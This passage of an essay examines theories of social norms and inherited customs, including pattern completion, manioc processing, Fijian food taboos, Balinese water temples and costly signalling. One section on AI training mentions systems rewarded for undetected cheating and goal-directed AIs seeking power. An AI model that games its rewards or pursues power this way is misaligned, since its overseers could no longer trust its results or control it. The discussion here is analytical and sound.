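Their example is Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and would come to mind whenever she saw an apple. If there were a plate instead of the banana, she wouldn't need to remember not to eat it, because the network already contains that knowledge.

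Of the sequences of questions a person can ask, Leibo and colleagues are most interested in one that starts with what kind of situation this is and what kind of person I am, and ends with "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" An Awá man smoking his feathers would not need a view about how arrows fly to answer that last question.

They want the theory to explain five regularities, or *stylized facts*:

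1. Norms depend on context. People may welcome a loud voice outdoors and object to it in a cinema.
2. Much of their content is arbitrary. Mourners could have worn another colour than black.
3. People mostly follow norms automatically, even while another task occupies their attention.
4. Norms can change quickly. In an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018), whole groups switched to a minority's convention once the minority passed about 25%.
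5. People maintain norms through sanctions, including gossip and frowns.

The explanations vary in strength. Context matters because it is part of what the network completes. Conventions can be arbitrary because people reproduce whatever has enough precedent, and they can change fast because each person who switches adds to the precedent for switching. The fifth fact follows from a definition, since Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative only when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. But their account also shows how sanctions can teach norms without harming the person criticised. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers nothing, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers.

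Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit norms. People can state an *explicit norm*, such as a law or a proverb, in words, and it affects what they do only when they bring it to mind. They follow an *implicit norm*, such as how far apart to stand while talking, without being able to state it. In the model, a new explicit norm is a stored memory, which Leibo and colleagues associate with the hippocampus. An implicit norm is part of the network's weights, the internal settings that learning adjusts, and they associate these with the neocortex. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit.

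This would explain why a tired guest forgets the host's rule about shoes but still lowers her voice at a funeral. It may also explain why people give such poor reasons for their customs. Someone guided by an implicit norm may have no reason ready and have to make one up when asked, which would fit the varied answers Staal got from the brahmins. Leibo and colleagues add that people usually follow the implicit norm when it conflicts with an explicit one, and that implicit norms change through repetition rather than argument.

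They then apply the theory to rationality, arguing that choosing by expected value is one culturally learned script among others. Economists teach it to students and reject papers that violate its axioms. Managers get into trouble for making decisions without a cost-benefit analysis. On this account, a hyper-rational agent that dismissed the Awá's feathers as mere custom would also be following a culturally learned script.

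Leibo and colleagues' evidence is that people learn when and how to calculate, but it doesn't follow that calculating is no better than the alternatives. Cultures teach and enforce arithmetic too, yet a shopkeeper who adds up wrongly loses money wherever she lives. The widow who paid the tailor to take her round in a circle would likewise be poorer in any society. Leibo and colleagues allow for this by saying that success in prediction or in reaching goals can reinforce a standard of reasoning.

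### Criticism from outside

If acting rationally means fitting a practice, it is unclear what standing an outsider has to criticize it. A vendetta, for example, has standards, skilled practitioners and a long history. A well-executed revenge killing reliably produces further revenge killings, so it seems to meet Grietzer's condition that high-scoring actions lead to more high-scoring actions. He grants that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves.

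MacIntyre has a partial answer. He says that outsiders can't judge a practice's internal goods, but they can still judge its effects on other people. Someone who has never fought a duel may be unable to appreciate a fine one, but can still see that duels kill people. He also says that a practice's standards are open to criticism and that practices depend on justice, courage and honesty, which gives participants grounds for reform. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* presents him as trying to resist and transform essentially the whole modern world, so his view doesn't lead him to defend whatever exists.

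Grietzer would appeal to the general virtues, since a vendetta is not kind. He also quotes Tao's remark that outside observers should take part in debates about what counts as good mathematics in a field. But if kindness is itself a practice, its standards come from the people who practise it, and an avenger might say that they have misunderstood what he owes his brother. Grietzer would have to reply that kindness can sustain itself across all of life in a way that vengeance can't. This claim is partly empirical, and he doesn't test it in his essay.

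Leibo and colleagues can explain how criticism happens. People belong to several groups at once, groups clash, and reformers often appeal to identity. But the theory is descriptive, so while it can predict whether a campaign against vendettas will succeed, it has no separate standard for saying the campaigners were right before they won.

Xunzi judged rituals by a standard outside the practices themselves. He denied that just any set of rituals would work, and held that the sages' rituals were legitimate because they matched what makes humans human. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, think the content of a norm could easily have been different. A critic may suspect that Xunzi mistook features of his own society for human nature, since he thought ritual should confirm natural distinctions, including the one between male and female.

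Xunzi faced outside criticism from the followers of the philosopher Mo Di, who attacked music as wasteful, much as an agent trying to save resources might object to smoking feathers. Xunzi replied that they had counted the materials and ignored music's effect on people. He said that suitable music makes the people harmonious, and that a harmonious people has a firm army and secure cities. A Mohist could weigh that answer without caring for music, so a defence of a practice can make sense to people outside it.

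Expected utility theory does little better here, because it gives no grounds for objecting to someone who consistently wants revenge for its own sake and pursues it efficiently.

### Whether the pattern theory predicts anything new

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than rational-choice theories, not that it makes new predictions. They accept that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts. But a rational-choice theorist must assume that people maximise utility and must also supply a utility function from outside the model. Leibo and colleagues assume only pattern completion, and let preferences emerge from experience.

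How much simpler this theory is depends on what one counts. It has one principle, pattern completion, but the network that completes the patterns contains a whole culture's worth of detail. A rational-choice theorist could fairly say that Leibo and colleagues have moved the unexplained preferences into the training data. The researchers could answer that we know where the training data come from, and that theorists often choose utility functions to fit the case. The earlier complaint that a utility function can fit any behaviour also applies to their theory, because a sufficiently flexible network can continue a pattern in almost any way.

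Some of Leibo and colleagues' claims seem to go beyond the standard theory. They expect basic logical skill to vary with the setting, and cite research by Mercier and Sperber in which people who fail an abstract logic task use the same rule competently in an argument. They expect standards of good reasoning to differ permanently between academic disciplines. They also point to traditional Hadza bow makers, who get most of their meat by hunting with their bows. In a study by Harris and colleagues (2021), these experts didn't know about some of the trade-offs in their designs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Leibo and colleagues think this would be mysterious if the bow makers were rational agents with an accurate model of bows.

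A rational-choice theorist has a reply to each. Thinking takes effort, which people may save for arguments that matter to them. Disciplines study different things and may need different methods. And copying a successful elder makes sense for someone who can't spend years making bows that fail. These replies are plausible, although they explain the behavior only after it has been observed.

A better test would change precedent while holding payoffs fixed. Leibo and colleagues define a person as sensitive to convention if replacing her memories of people doing one thing with memories of people doing another makes her more likely to do the second. A standard maximiser should respond only if the new memories tell her something about the consequences. An experimenter could therefore study choices made in private between two options known to be equally good. If people still followed precedent,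 a rational-choice theorist could explain it by adding a taste for conformity to their preferences, but would have to say in advance how strong that taste is. The claim that repetition shifts implicit norms but argument doesn't can also be tested.

Even if Leibo and colleagues succeed, they will have explained only some customs. They set out to explain norms between strangers, and they say little about how children first acquire a culture. Their definition of a norm also mostly excludes friendship and family life, which are central examples for MacIntyre and Grietzer.

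### Whether training for outcomes would produce goal-directed agents anyway

Even if people reason by taking part in practices, it may be hard to build machines that do. In reinforcement learning, developers score what a system does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they score only results, the system is like a child who plays a game for sweets, because winning by undetected cheating is rewarded as much as winning honestly.

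The forum post *Aligning to Virtues* favours giving AIs virtues such as integrity and kindness rather than goals, because an AI with goals has an incentive to gain power to achieve them. Its author expects virtues to survive attempts to train them away, since someone committed to honesty is harder to talk into a white lie than someone who weighs up consequences. One commenter on the post thinks reinforcement learning almost inherently erodes virtue, because it wears down any inclination to resist temptation. Another argues that even if somebody built an AI committed to fair play, it would lose out to one willing to do whatever it takes. Neither the author nor these commenters report experiments to support their opinions.

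Grietzer thinks training pressure could favour practices. When an honest act leads to further opportunities for honesty, its success reinforces honesty. An agent that pursues an outcome by any means has to worry about what those means will turn into. He compares such an agent to a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases the police's funding whenever they report an anti-democratic agitator. The police may end up distorting the aim they were meant to serve.

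Grietzer's argument requires that developers can rate actions for a quality such as kindness, and that the system generalises from those ratings to new cases. Acting well must also build up resources for acting well again. For example, a young actor can start in a regional theatre, where good performances bring better directors and more chances to improve, instead of first becoming president of the United States and then asking famous directors for parts. The system must also be able to gain any skill that developers need without losing the quality. Grietzer believes that an engineering manager can become steadily more effective without becoming less nice. That may be true, but the commenter doubts that it also holds for an AI competing with ruthless rivals, and Grietzer claims only that practices can compete in normal circumstances.

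MacIntyre's example of a chess lesson partly supports both sides. The teacher rewards outcomes and the child still comes to love the game, so rewarding outcomes doesn't have to produce someone who cares only about outcomes. But MacIntyre says only that we may hope for this, and the child has human capacities for enjoyment that a machine may lack.

Leibo and colleagues would question whether goal-directed behaviour requires a utility maximiser. A trained network given the text "The goal is to maximize quarterly profits" will continue with the strategies that businesses use, because that is how such texts continue. They describe this as completing a pattern in which the goal is part of the context. The difference may matter little to the people affected. A florist that had only learned to continue the story of a profitable shop could order the same lilies, and care as little about the funeral,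 as one that wanted the profit.

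## Useful knowledge in customs that nobody can explain

The Hadza hunt successfully with bows that their makers can't fully explain. If customs like this bow-making hold useful knowledge, a hyper-rational agent has a reason to follow them even if it doesn't value tradition or take part in any practice, much as a patient has a reason to take a medicine she doesn't understand.

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people depend on many useful customs they cannot explain. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* presents long extracts from his chapter on the subject. A procedure has *causal opacity* when its users cannot tell which steps produce its effect, or how. For example, it is much harder to see why a cook should leave grated manioc for two days before baking it than why she should peel an orange.

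### How copying accumulates knowledge

People can build up good procedures without understanding them if households do things differently, if the young copy their elders fairly faithfully, and if they tend to copy whoever is doing well. Suppose that 10% of the households in a village let their dough rest before baking. Of these, 90% stay healthy, against 70% of the others, but nobody knows that the resting matters. Each young adult simply copies the cooking of a healthy household picked at random. If *p* is the share of households that rest their dough, the share in the next generation is

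$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.7\,(1-p)}$$

The share who rest the dough rises from 10% to 12.5% in one generation, to about 58% after ten, and to about 94% after twenty, which is five centuries at 25 years a generation. By then, the only reason they can give for resting it is that their parents did.

The same process can spread steps that do nothing. If the healthy households happened to sing while they baked, the young would copy the singing along with the resting. A newcomer who wanted to save time couldn't tell from watching which step was safe to drop. This may be why people in experiments copy even steps that look irrelevant, a habit psychologists call overimitation.

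### Manioc

Henrich's main example is manioc, also called cassava, a starchy root that is a staple for more than 750 million people. Crushing or chewing its "bitter" varieties releases cyanide from compounds in the root. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly these varieties even though less toxic ones are available. The chapter *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* suggests that higher yields may explain the choice.

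Tukanoan women process the roots over several days:

1. They scrape the roots and grate them.
2. They wash the pulp, which separates it into liquid, starch and fibre.
3. They boil the liquid to make a drink.
4. They leave the starch and fibre for two more days, then bake them into bread.

This takes about a quarter of a woman's day. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage until very little was left.

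A mother who wanted to find out which steps she needs might reason that the aim is to remove the bitter taste, and try simply boiling the roots. The bitterness would go, and nobody would get diarrhoea or start vomiting, because boiling also prevents acute poisoning. She would have more time for her children. But boiling leaves enough cyanide to cause chronic poisoning, which can take years to appear and may bring goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs. Even then, she would have trouble connecting the illness with a food that everyone had eaten for years. Her test could not detect chronic poisoning, because the first few months would look the same whether or not her shortcut was safe.

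Her neighbours couldn't have warned her from experience either. When a whole community processes its manioc properly, children grow up without seeing anyone poisoned, so they don't see why the custom is needed.

Researchers disagree about how far people follow the procedure on faith. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the most laborious steps have obvious rewards, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Only the final wait has a purely hidden health benefit, and waiting takes little effort. When they emailed Dufour to ask whether the wait affected the taste, she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman made her bread. Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have acquired this taste because they already made bread that way. They propose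 giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait to see which they prefer.

If Mercier and Morin are right, manioc is weak evidence that people copy blindly, but it is still good evidence that a custom can protect people in a way they don't notice. A cook who found a quick way to make the bread taste sour would satisfy everyone who ate it but remove the protection.

The health evidence also has a gap. Henrich says societies in the Americas that have eaten bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic poisoning, while outbreaks have occurred in Africa, especially where the crop is new. The forum user DirectedEvolution asks whether Amazonians might instead have evolved a metabolism that clears cyanide better. Dufour's measurements show that processing removes the poison, but not how much of the difference in health is due to processing.

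A reader of Mercier and Morin's post pointed them to an outbreak of paralysis that the physician Hans Rosling investigated in 1981. Everyone in the district knew that cassava needed three days of processing, and nobody had heard of a poisoning. Then the harvest failed and the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold theirs, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots straight from the fields. Mercier replied that this looked like acute poisoning, which is easier to trace to its cause than chronic poisoning.

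### Fijian food taboos

In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) studied a group of taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, measuring both what people avoid and how often they fall ill. Reef fish are the main source of protein there, but large ones can carry ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain. The toxins cause diarrhoea and tingling, occasionally kill, and can harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once.

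The researchers asked women which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. For pregnancy, more than 87% of 70 women named the toxic animals on the list: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Fewer than 5% named any of seven other foods, including yams, cassava and fruit. Most women dropped the turtle taboo while breastfeeding, and only a slim majority kept the shark taboo. This may be because turtle and shark are less toxic than the other three animals and nursing mothers need more calories, though Henrich and Henrich admit they thought of this explanation afterwards.

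They then used interviews with 75 women, covering 269 pregnancies, to estimate how often the women had had fish poisoning. The annual rate was 7% when the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. Morning sickness accounts for some of the drop during pregnancy, since many women can't bear the smell of fish in the first trimester. Over the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, the rate was still about 30% below normal, at 4.8%.

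Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that these figures don't prove that the taboos prevent poisoning. Almost every woman followed the main taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who didn't, and pregnant women may have changed their behaviour in other ways. The breastfeeding result is harder to explain by other causes, because nursing women reported craving fish and needed more food, yet fell ill least often.

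Almost none of the women said they had learned the taboos from their own experience. Most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law. Nearly a third mentioned elders, and nearly a quarter mentioned "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. When the researchers asked villagers to name the wise women, one person received 60 nominations, almost twice as many as anyone else. These answers fit a model in which people learn from their families first, then correct what they learned by copying someone with a better reputation.

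The learning process that protected women from toxic fish also led some of them to avoid safe foods. Some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but resemble morays, and these women tended to know the other taboos less well. Some avoided octopus, which villagers found hard to classify as a fish or as another kind of animal.

The reasons for the taboos are also partly known. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records explicit beliefs from other parts of the country about which fish are poisonous and when. One species of moray, for example, is said to be toxic in the season of an edible sea worm. In other places, pregnancy taboos may protect nobody. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, a study from South Africa's Eastern Cape, found no established link between the forbidden foods, which include fish, potatoes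 and peaches, and the harms that women feared from them. Some women still believed they had seen those harms in local children.

### A wheel that its makers didn't understand

Field studies rarely show how a custom developed, because nobody recorded the earlier versions. In 2019 a team led by Maxime Derex published an experiment in which a simple technology improved in the laboratory. French university students moved the weights on a wheel, one on each of its four spokes, to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their results to the next student in a chain of five.

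Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. When asked to predict the faster wheel in each of ten pairs, the first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47.

In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. The wheel goes faster when the weights are near the axle, and when they are placed so that it starts with its centre of mass high and slightly forward. Most theories covered at most one of these factors, and inheriting an incomplete theory narrowed what students tried. Those who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle tried mainly balanced wheels, and came to understand that factor better and the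 other one worse.

Other researchers question how widely this result applies. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that sitting at a screen is very unlike making a bow and hunting with it, and that the participants had all studied some physics at school. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study that used the same framework, in which understanding did help people improve the technology.

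The students also had a big advantage over a Tukanoan cook, because they received a precise result after every attempt. The experiment makes it plausible that people could improve a bow this way, since a hunter soon finds out how well it shoots. It is weaker evidence about manioc, where the relevant result arrives years later and has many possible causes.

### Balinese water temples

Some customs work only when many people follow them, so no individual can test them by doing something else. On the rice terraces of Bali, farmers who all plant at once may run short of water, especially those far downstream, but if they stagger their planting, pests can move from field to field and always find food. Galesic's *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* describes this trade-off as the problem that the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer studied in a 1993 paper.

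Farmers traditionally set the planting dates through ceremonies at water temples. The farmers belong to irrigation groups called *subaks*, each with 50 to 400 members. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* explains how the temples connect these groups. One temple serves several subaks that share a weir or spring, a higher one unites a dozen or more subaks along a stretch of river, and the main temple stands beside a volcanic lake.

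In the early 1970s, the Indonesian government promoted new rice varieties, fertiliser and pesticides, and required farmers to replant immediately after each harvest. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* calls the consequences disastrous. According to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, farmers asked to return to the temple schedule, and officials scolded them for religious conservatism.

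Lansing and Kremer built a computer model of the rivers, fields and pests to compare ways of scheduling the crops. The Santa Fe Institute reports that temple networks formed on their own in the model and reached a scale of coordination that maximised yields. Lansing found that such networks emerged almost every time he ran the model.

In later work, Lansing used a simple game between two farmers to show that worse pests can increase the total harvest. Say a full crop is worth 1 to each farmer. Planting at the same time costs the downstream farmer 0.3 in lost water, and planting at different times costs each of them 0.2 in pest damage. The upstream farmer therefore wants to plant on the same date, while the downstream farmer wants different dates. If each picks a date at random, they match half the time and harvest 1.65 between them on average. If pest damage rises to 0.4, both want to plant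 together, and they harvest 1.7. They still need a way to agree on a date, and a temple can provide it.

A model of this kind shows only that local adjustments could have produced the temple network. The poor results of the 1970s are also inconclusive, because the government changed the seeds and chemicals at the same time as the calendar. Some social scientists remain sceptical of Lansing's account. Farmers may also understand more of the system than its religious form suggests. In the magazine Rethink, Lansing says that they learned to control pests by flooding their fields after harvest. But a farmer could know this without knowing how many subaks should do it in the same week.

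### Burke, Hayek and Chesterton's fence

Edmund Burke defended customs on similar grounds in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He wrote that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations and of ages". As a claim about evidence, this means that a custom tried over generations reflects far more experience than one reformer can gather. But the trials count as separate evidence only if people could have noticed a bad result and changed the custom. A thousand villagers who all copied the same ancestor without checking add very little to what the ancestor knew.

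The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that groups with helpful rules prospered and grew, or attracted imitators, so the rules that survive may contain knowledge that no member of the group has. He didn't conclude that people should keep every rule, and he wrote an essay explaining why he was not a conservative. His argument works only if groups differed in their rules, the rules affected how the groups fared, and there was enough time for this to matter. An objection on the University of Notre Dame page is that this process favours survival and reproduction, which may not make a custom truer, kinder or more enjoyable.

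In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would refuse permission until the reformer could say what the fence was for. The claim is that failing to see a use for something is poor evidence that it has none. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 30% chance that a custom is useful, and knows that newcomers see no point in 90% of useful customs and all useless ones. If he sees no point in this one, he should lower his estimate only to about 28%.

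Chesterton's rule that a fence should not be removed until we know why it was put up suits fences, because somebody must have built them for a reason. It works less well for a custom that grew by selective copying, since perhaps nobody ever knew the reason for it. Taken literally, the rule would protect such customs until someone worked out what they did, so useless ones would be kept indefinitely. John Stuart Mill took nearly the opposite view. He thought that someone who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and that rational people should look for the reasons.

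### A worked example

The cases above suggest how a hyper-rational agent might treat a custom that nobody can explain. Suppose it starts by giving a 0.3 probability to the custom's being protective. It thinks that a protective custom has a 0.8 chance of surviving for as long as this one has, and that any other custom has a 0.4 chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that the custom is protective becomes

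$$P(\text{protective} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.52} \approx 0.46$$

If the burden of keeping the custom is 1 unit and the harm it may prevent is 20 units, the expected benefit is about 0.46 × 20 = 9.2 units. This exceeds the burden, so the agent should keep the custom even though it is more likely than not to be useless.

The decision depends mostly on how much harm the custom might prevent. The agent should keep the custom whenever the probability that it prevents the harm is above 1/20, so it would have kept it at 0.3 too. The custom's survival affects the decision when the stakes are lower. If the harm were 2.5, the expected benefit would be 0.75 before the agent considered survival and about 1.15 afterwards, which is just enough to justify keeping the custom.

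The starting probability also needs some support. A probability of 0.3 may be reasonable for a way of preparing a toxic root, but it seems far too high for the colour of mourning clothes. If it were 0.01, the custom's survival would raise it only to about 0.02, and the expected benefit of 0.4 would be less than the burden of following the custom. Unless people have to justify these numbers, they could defend any custom by imagining a large enough disaster.

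### When punishment keeps a custom alive

The main objection to this reasoning is that useless customs may survive just as well as useful ones. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose following a rule costs a villager *c*, breaking it costs her *p* if everyone punishes her, and a share *y* of the villagers actually punish. She does better by complying whenever

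$$py > c$$

If following a rule sets a villager back 1 point and being punished by the whole village sets them back 5, the villager does better by complying once more than 20% of the village punishes violations. This threshold doesn't depend on what the rule achieves, so it is the same for avoiding toxic fish as for avoiding peaches.

It is less obvious why anyone would punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that villagers who comply but leave the punishing to others still benefit from it. Boyd and Richerson's solution was a strategy of also punishing people who fail to punish. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, add that punishing is only a small burden once almost everyone complies, because punishers seldom have to act. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, found that even norms that lower the payoffs of both individuals and groups can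 persist in a stable equilibrium.

If punishment gives protective and useless customs the same 0.8 chance of survival, the calculation becomes

$$P(\text{protective} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = 0.3$$

The agent has then learned nothing from the custom's age. It should still keep the custom if the harm is 20, but it should now drop it if the harm is 2.5.

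Boyd and Richerson's result explains why a custom persists once enough people enforce it, but not how it became common. Groups with costly rules may lose members to neighbouring groups or start to imitate those groups, which would restore some of Hayek's filter, so the two survival rates needn't be equal. But an agent should still give less weight to a custom's age when it sees people enforcing the custom than when people are free to drop it.

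In *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to their study, Henrich and Henrich report that Fijian women expected the community to be angry with someone who broke a food taboo. Such anger could maintain a taboo whether or not it protected anybody, so the age of the taboos is weak evidence that they do. The match between the taboos and the toxins is much better evidence. The list of 17 foods included ten kinds of animal, five of them toxic. If women had chosen five of the ten at random, they would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the toxic ones. This overstates the case a little, since a simple rule against large sea animals would have picked out the same five. Even so, punishment alone would not explain why the taboos covered those animals and not most other fish.

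### Changed conditions and cheap tests

A custom that once protected people may no longer do so. Henrich describes a study by the biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, who collected 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. Cooks in hotter climates used more spices, including more of the ones that kill bacteria best, which suggests that spices protected people from spoiled meat. Refrigerators now provide much of that protection. If an agent thought an old danger had a one-half chance of still being present, it would cut the probability in the worked example from 0.46 to 0.23.

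A custom can also stop giving people enough protection when conditions change. A contributor to a discussion hosted by the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, reports that drought can raise the level of cyanide-producing compounds in cassava. It can also leave people with less water for processing and fewer other crops to eat. A household that followed its usual procedure might then eat more poison than earlier generations did.

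An agent that can test a custom at low cost needn't defer to it. In the worked example, keeping the custom costs 1, and there is a 0.54 chance that it is useless. If that cost recurs every year, a conclusive test would save 0.54 a year on average, so a test costing 3 would recover its cost in under six years. A chemist who can measure cyanide could drop any manioc step that makes no difference to it, but she would first have to ask what else the step did, as Mercier and Morin asked about the taste.

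Sometimes an agent that understands a custom can replace it. The Naskapi, foragers in Labrador, used to decide where to hunt caribou by heating a shoulder blade over coals and reading the cracks as a map. Henrich suggests that the cracks were more or less random, which would have stopped hunters from returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. An agent that knew this could roll dice instead, but hunters who knew it might do worse, because they might start ignoring the bone and following their hunches.

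Customs like the Balinese calendar are the hardest to test, because everybody has to change at once and a mistake can mean losing a season's food. Lansing and Kremer used a model to compare schedules without risking a harvest, although a simulation can show only the effects its designers thought to include.

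## How rituals and rules without direct benefit support cooperation

A custom can be useful even if it contains no knowledge about food, pests or bows. By following it together, people may learn which of their neighbours intend to stay in the group and which would step in if somebody broke a rule. A hyper-rational agent that depends on other people has to predict their behaviour, so it needs this information as much as they do.

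### Public ceremonies and common knowledge

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, can repair a flood wall together but not alone. Each gains 4 if both turn up. Someone who turns up alone loses 2, and someone who stays at home gains 1 whatever the other does. In the table, Ana's payoff comes first.

| | Ben works | Ben stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works** | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
| **Ana stays at home** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

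If Ana thinks Ben will come with probability *p*, she does better by working when

$$4p - 2(1-p) > 1$$

which means when *p* is above 0.5. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, because each person wants to take part only if others do.

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that public ceremonies help people solve such problems by creating *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

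Say a messenger goes door to door with news that the wall needs repairing tomorrow, but reaches only 70% of the village. Ana hears it. She thinks that Ben, if he heard it too, would have a 60% chance of risking the trip, since he would be just as unsure about her. The chance that he comes is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Working has an expected payoff of 0.52, so she stays at home. Now say someone announces the repair in the village square, where Ana and Ben can see each other listening. Ana knows that Ben heard. Even if she still gives him only a 60% chance of coming, working has an expected payoff of 1.6, so she goes. Ben can work this out too, which gives him less reason to hesitate.

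The announcement doesn't guarantee success. If each person expected the other to stay in bed, both would be right to stay in bed, no matter how many people had been in the square.

In Chwe's example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and join her for a drink, and each wants to go mainly for the other's company. One colleague sees the other look up, so he knows she heard. But he can't tell whether she has spotted him, so he doesn't know whether she knows he heard, and he stays on the bus.

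Nobody on a bus thinks through an endless series of such steps, an objection Chwe discusses. People may not need to if they can notice that everyone is watching the same thing. An experiment in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* suggests that publicity itself makes a difference. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working together for a higher one, which they would get only if their partner chose the same. More of them chose to work together when they heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker than when a messenger told both partners or when each partner found out separately.

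Chwe uses this idea to explain features of ritual that add little to its message. When a speaker repeats a phrase, listeners realise that others have probably caught it too. In a group dance, anyone who stops paying attention spoils the pattern, so each dancer can tell that the rest are following. People who sit in an inward-facing circle, as in the kivas of the prehistoric American Southwest, can check one another's faces. A more familiar explanation is that dancing and sitting together stir people's emotions. Both explanations could be true, but an agent without those emotions would still find the information useful.

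Chwe points out that people need shared symbols to know how others will understand a message, and that precedent can also create common knowledge. If a village has repaired its wall on the morning after the spring festival for sixty years, everyone knows that repairs will follow the festival. A highly rational agent might propose replacing the festival with a loudspeaker announcement, but villagers would need time to become as confident that others would act on it, and the wall might collapse in the meantime.

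### Costly observances and commitment

Ana may also want to know whether Ben will still do his share next year. He can promise to, but someone who planned to leave would make the same promise.

*Costly signalling* is a way round this problem. In a commune that shares its harvest, membership might be worth 10 to someone who means to stay and work, and 4 to someone who means to eat through the winter and leave. If joining is free, both will join. If the commune requires fasts and long prayers that are worth −6 to anyone who performs them, the worker still comes out 4 ahead, but the freeloader would end up 2 behind and stays away. The fasts can serve this purpose without improving anyone's health, as long as the total burden is between 4 and 10, which is enough to deter the freeloader but not the worker.

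*Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) applies this reasoning to religion, building on William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment to a group. Communes are a good test of the theory because they collapse if members won't share the work, and because they differ widely in what they demand of members.

Early comparisons found that religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes that operated in the United States between 1776 and 1900, and found that 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, against 17% of the secular ones. But religious communes could last longer for reasons other than their rituals and rules. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested that members expect their main reward after death, so a few miserable years don't prove that the project has failed. Religious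 doctrine can also settle who is in charge.

*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members with how long the communes survived. Among religious communes, those that demanded more tended to last longer, but this was not true of secular communes. Costly signalling predicts the first result but has trouble explaining the second, because giving up meat or alcohol should deter freeloaders just as well in a secular commune. Perhaps people will keep up a burdensome observance for years only if they think it is sacred. In that case the benefit depends partly on the belief, and a commune couldn't get the same benefit by inventing arbitrary hardships.

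Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, questioned the link between religion and commune survival. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000 and found that religion had no significant direct effect once they accounted for several other differences between communes. The number of members, land ownership and the commune's age did matter. They also included joining fees, income sharing and shared meals, but don't list any of these as significant.

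Their study is a weaker test of ritual than of religion, because they recorded whether a commune had a religious path but not how much it demanded. A group that met for an occasional prayer counted the same as one with daily fasts. The directories they used left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the most demanding religious communities in the country. Controlling for age could also hide part of religion's effect, since a commune that religion had helped to survive until 1995 would appear in the data as an old one. Even so, their results are a good reason not to treat the nineteenth-century figures as a measure of religion's effect. The data from both centuries are observational, so other differences between the communes could also account for the results.

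A weekly observance may test commitment to a commune better than a large joining fee, though a maximiser might prefer the fee because it would deter freeloaders and pay for a barn. A rich freeloader might easily afford a fee that a poor but devoted worker could not. Members also pay the fee only once, whereas a weekly observance keeps showing whether they are still committed.

### The silly-rules model

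Fasts impress other members of a group because they are hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even very easy rules can help a group, because whenever someone might break one, members have a chance to see who enforces the rules.

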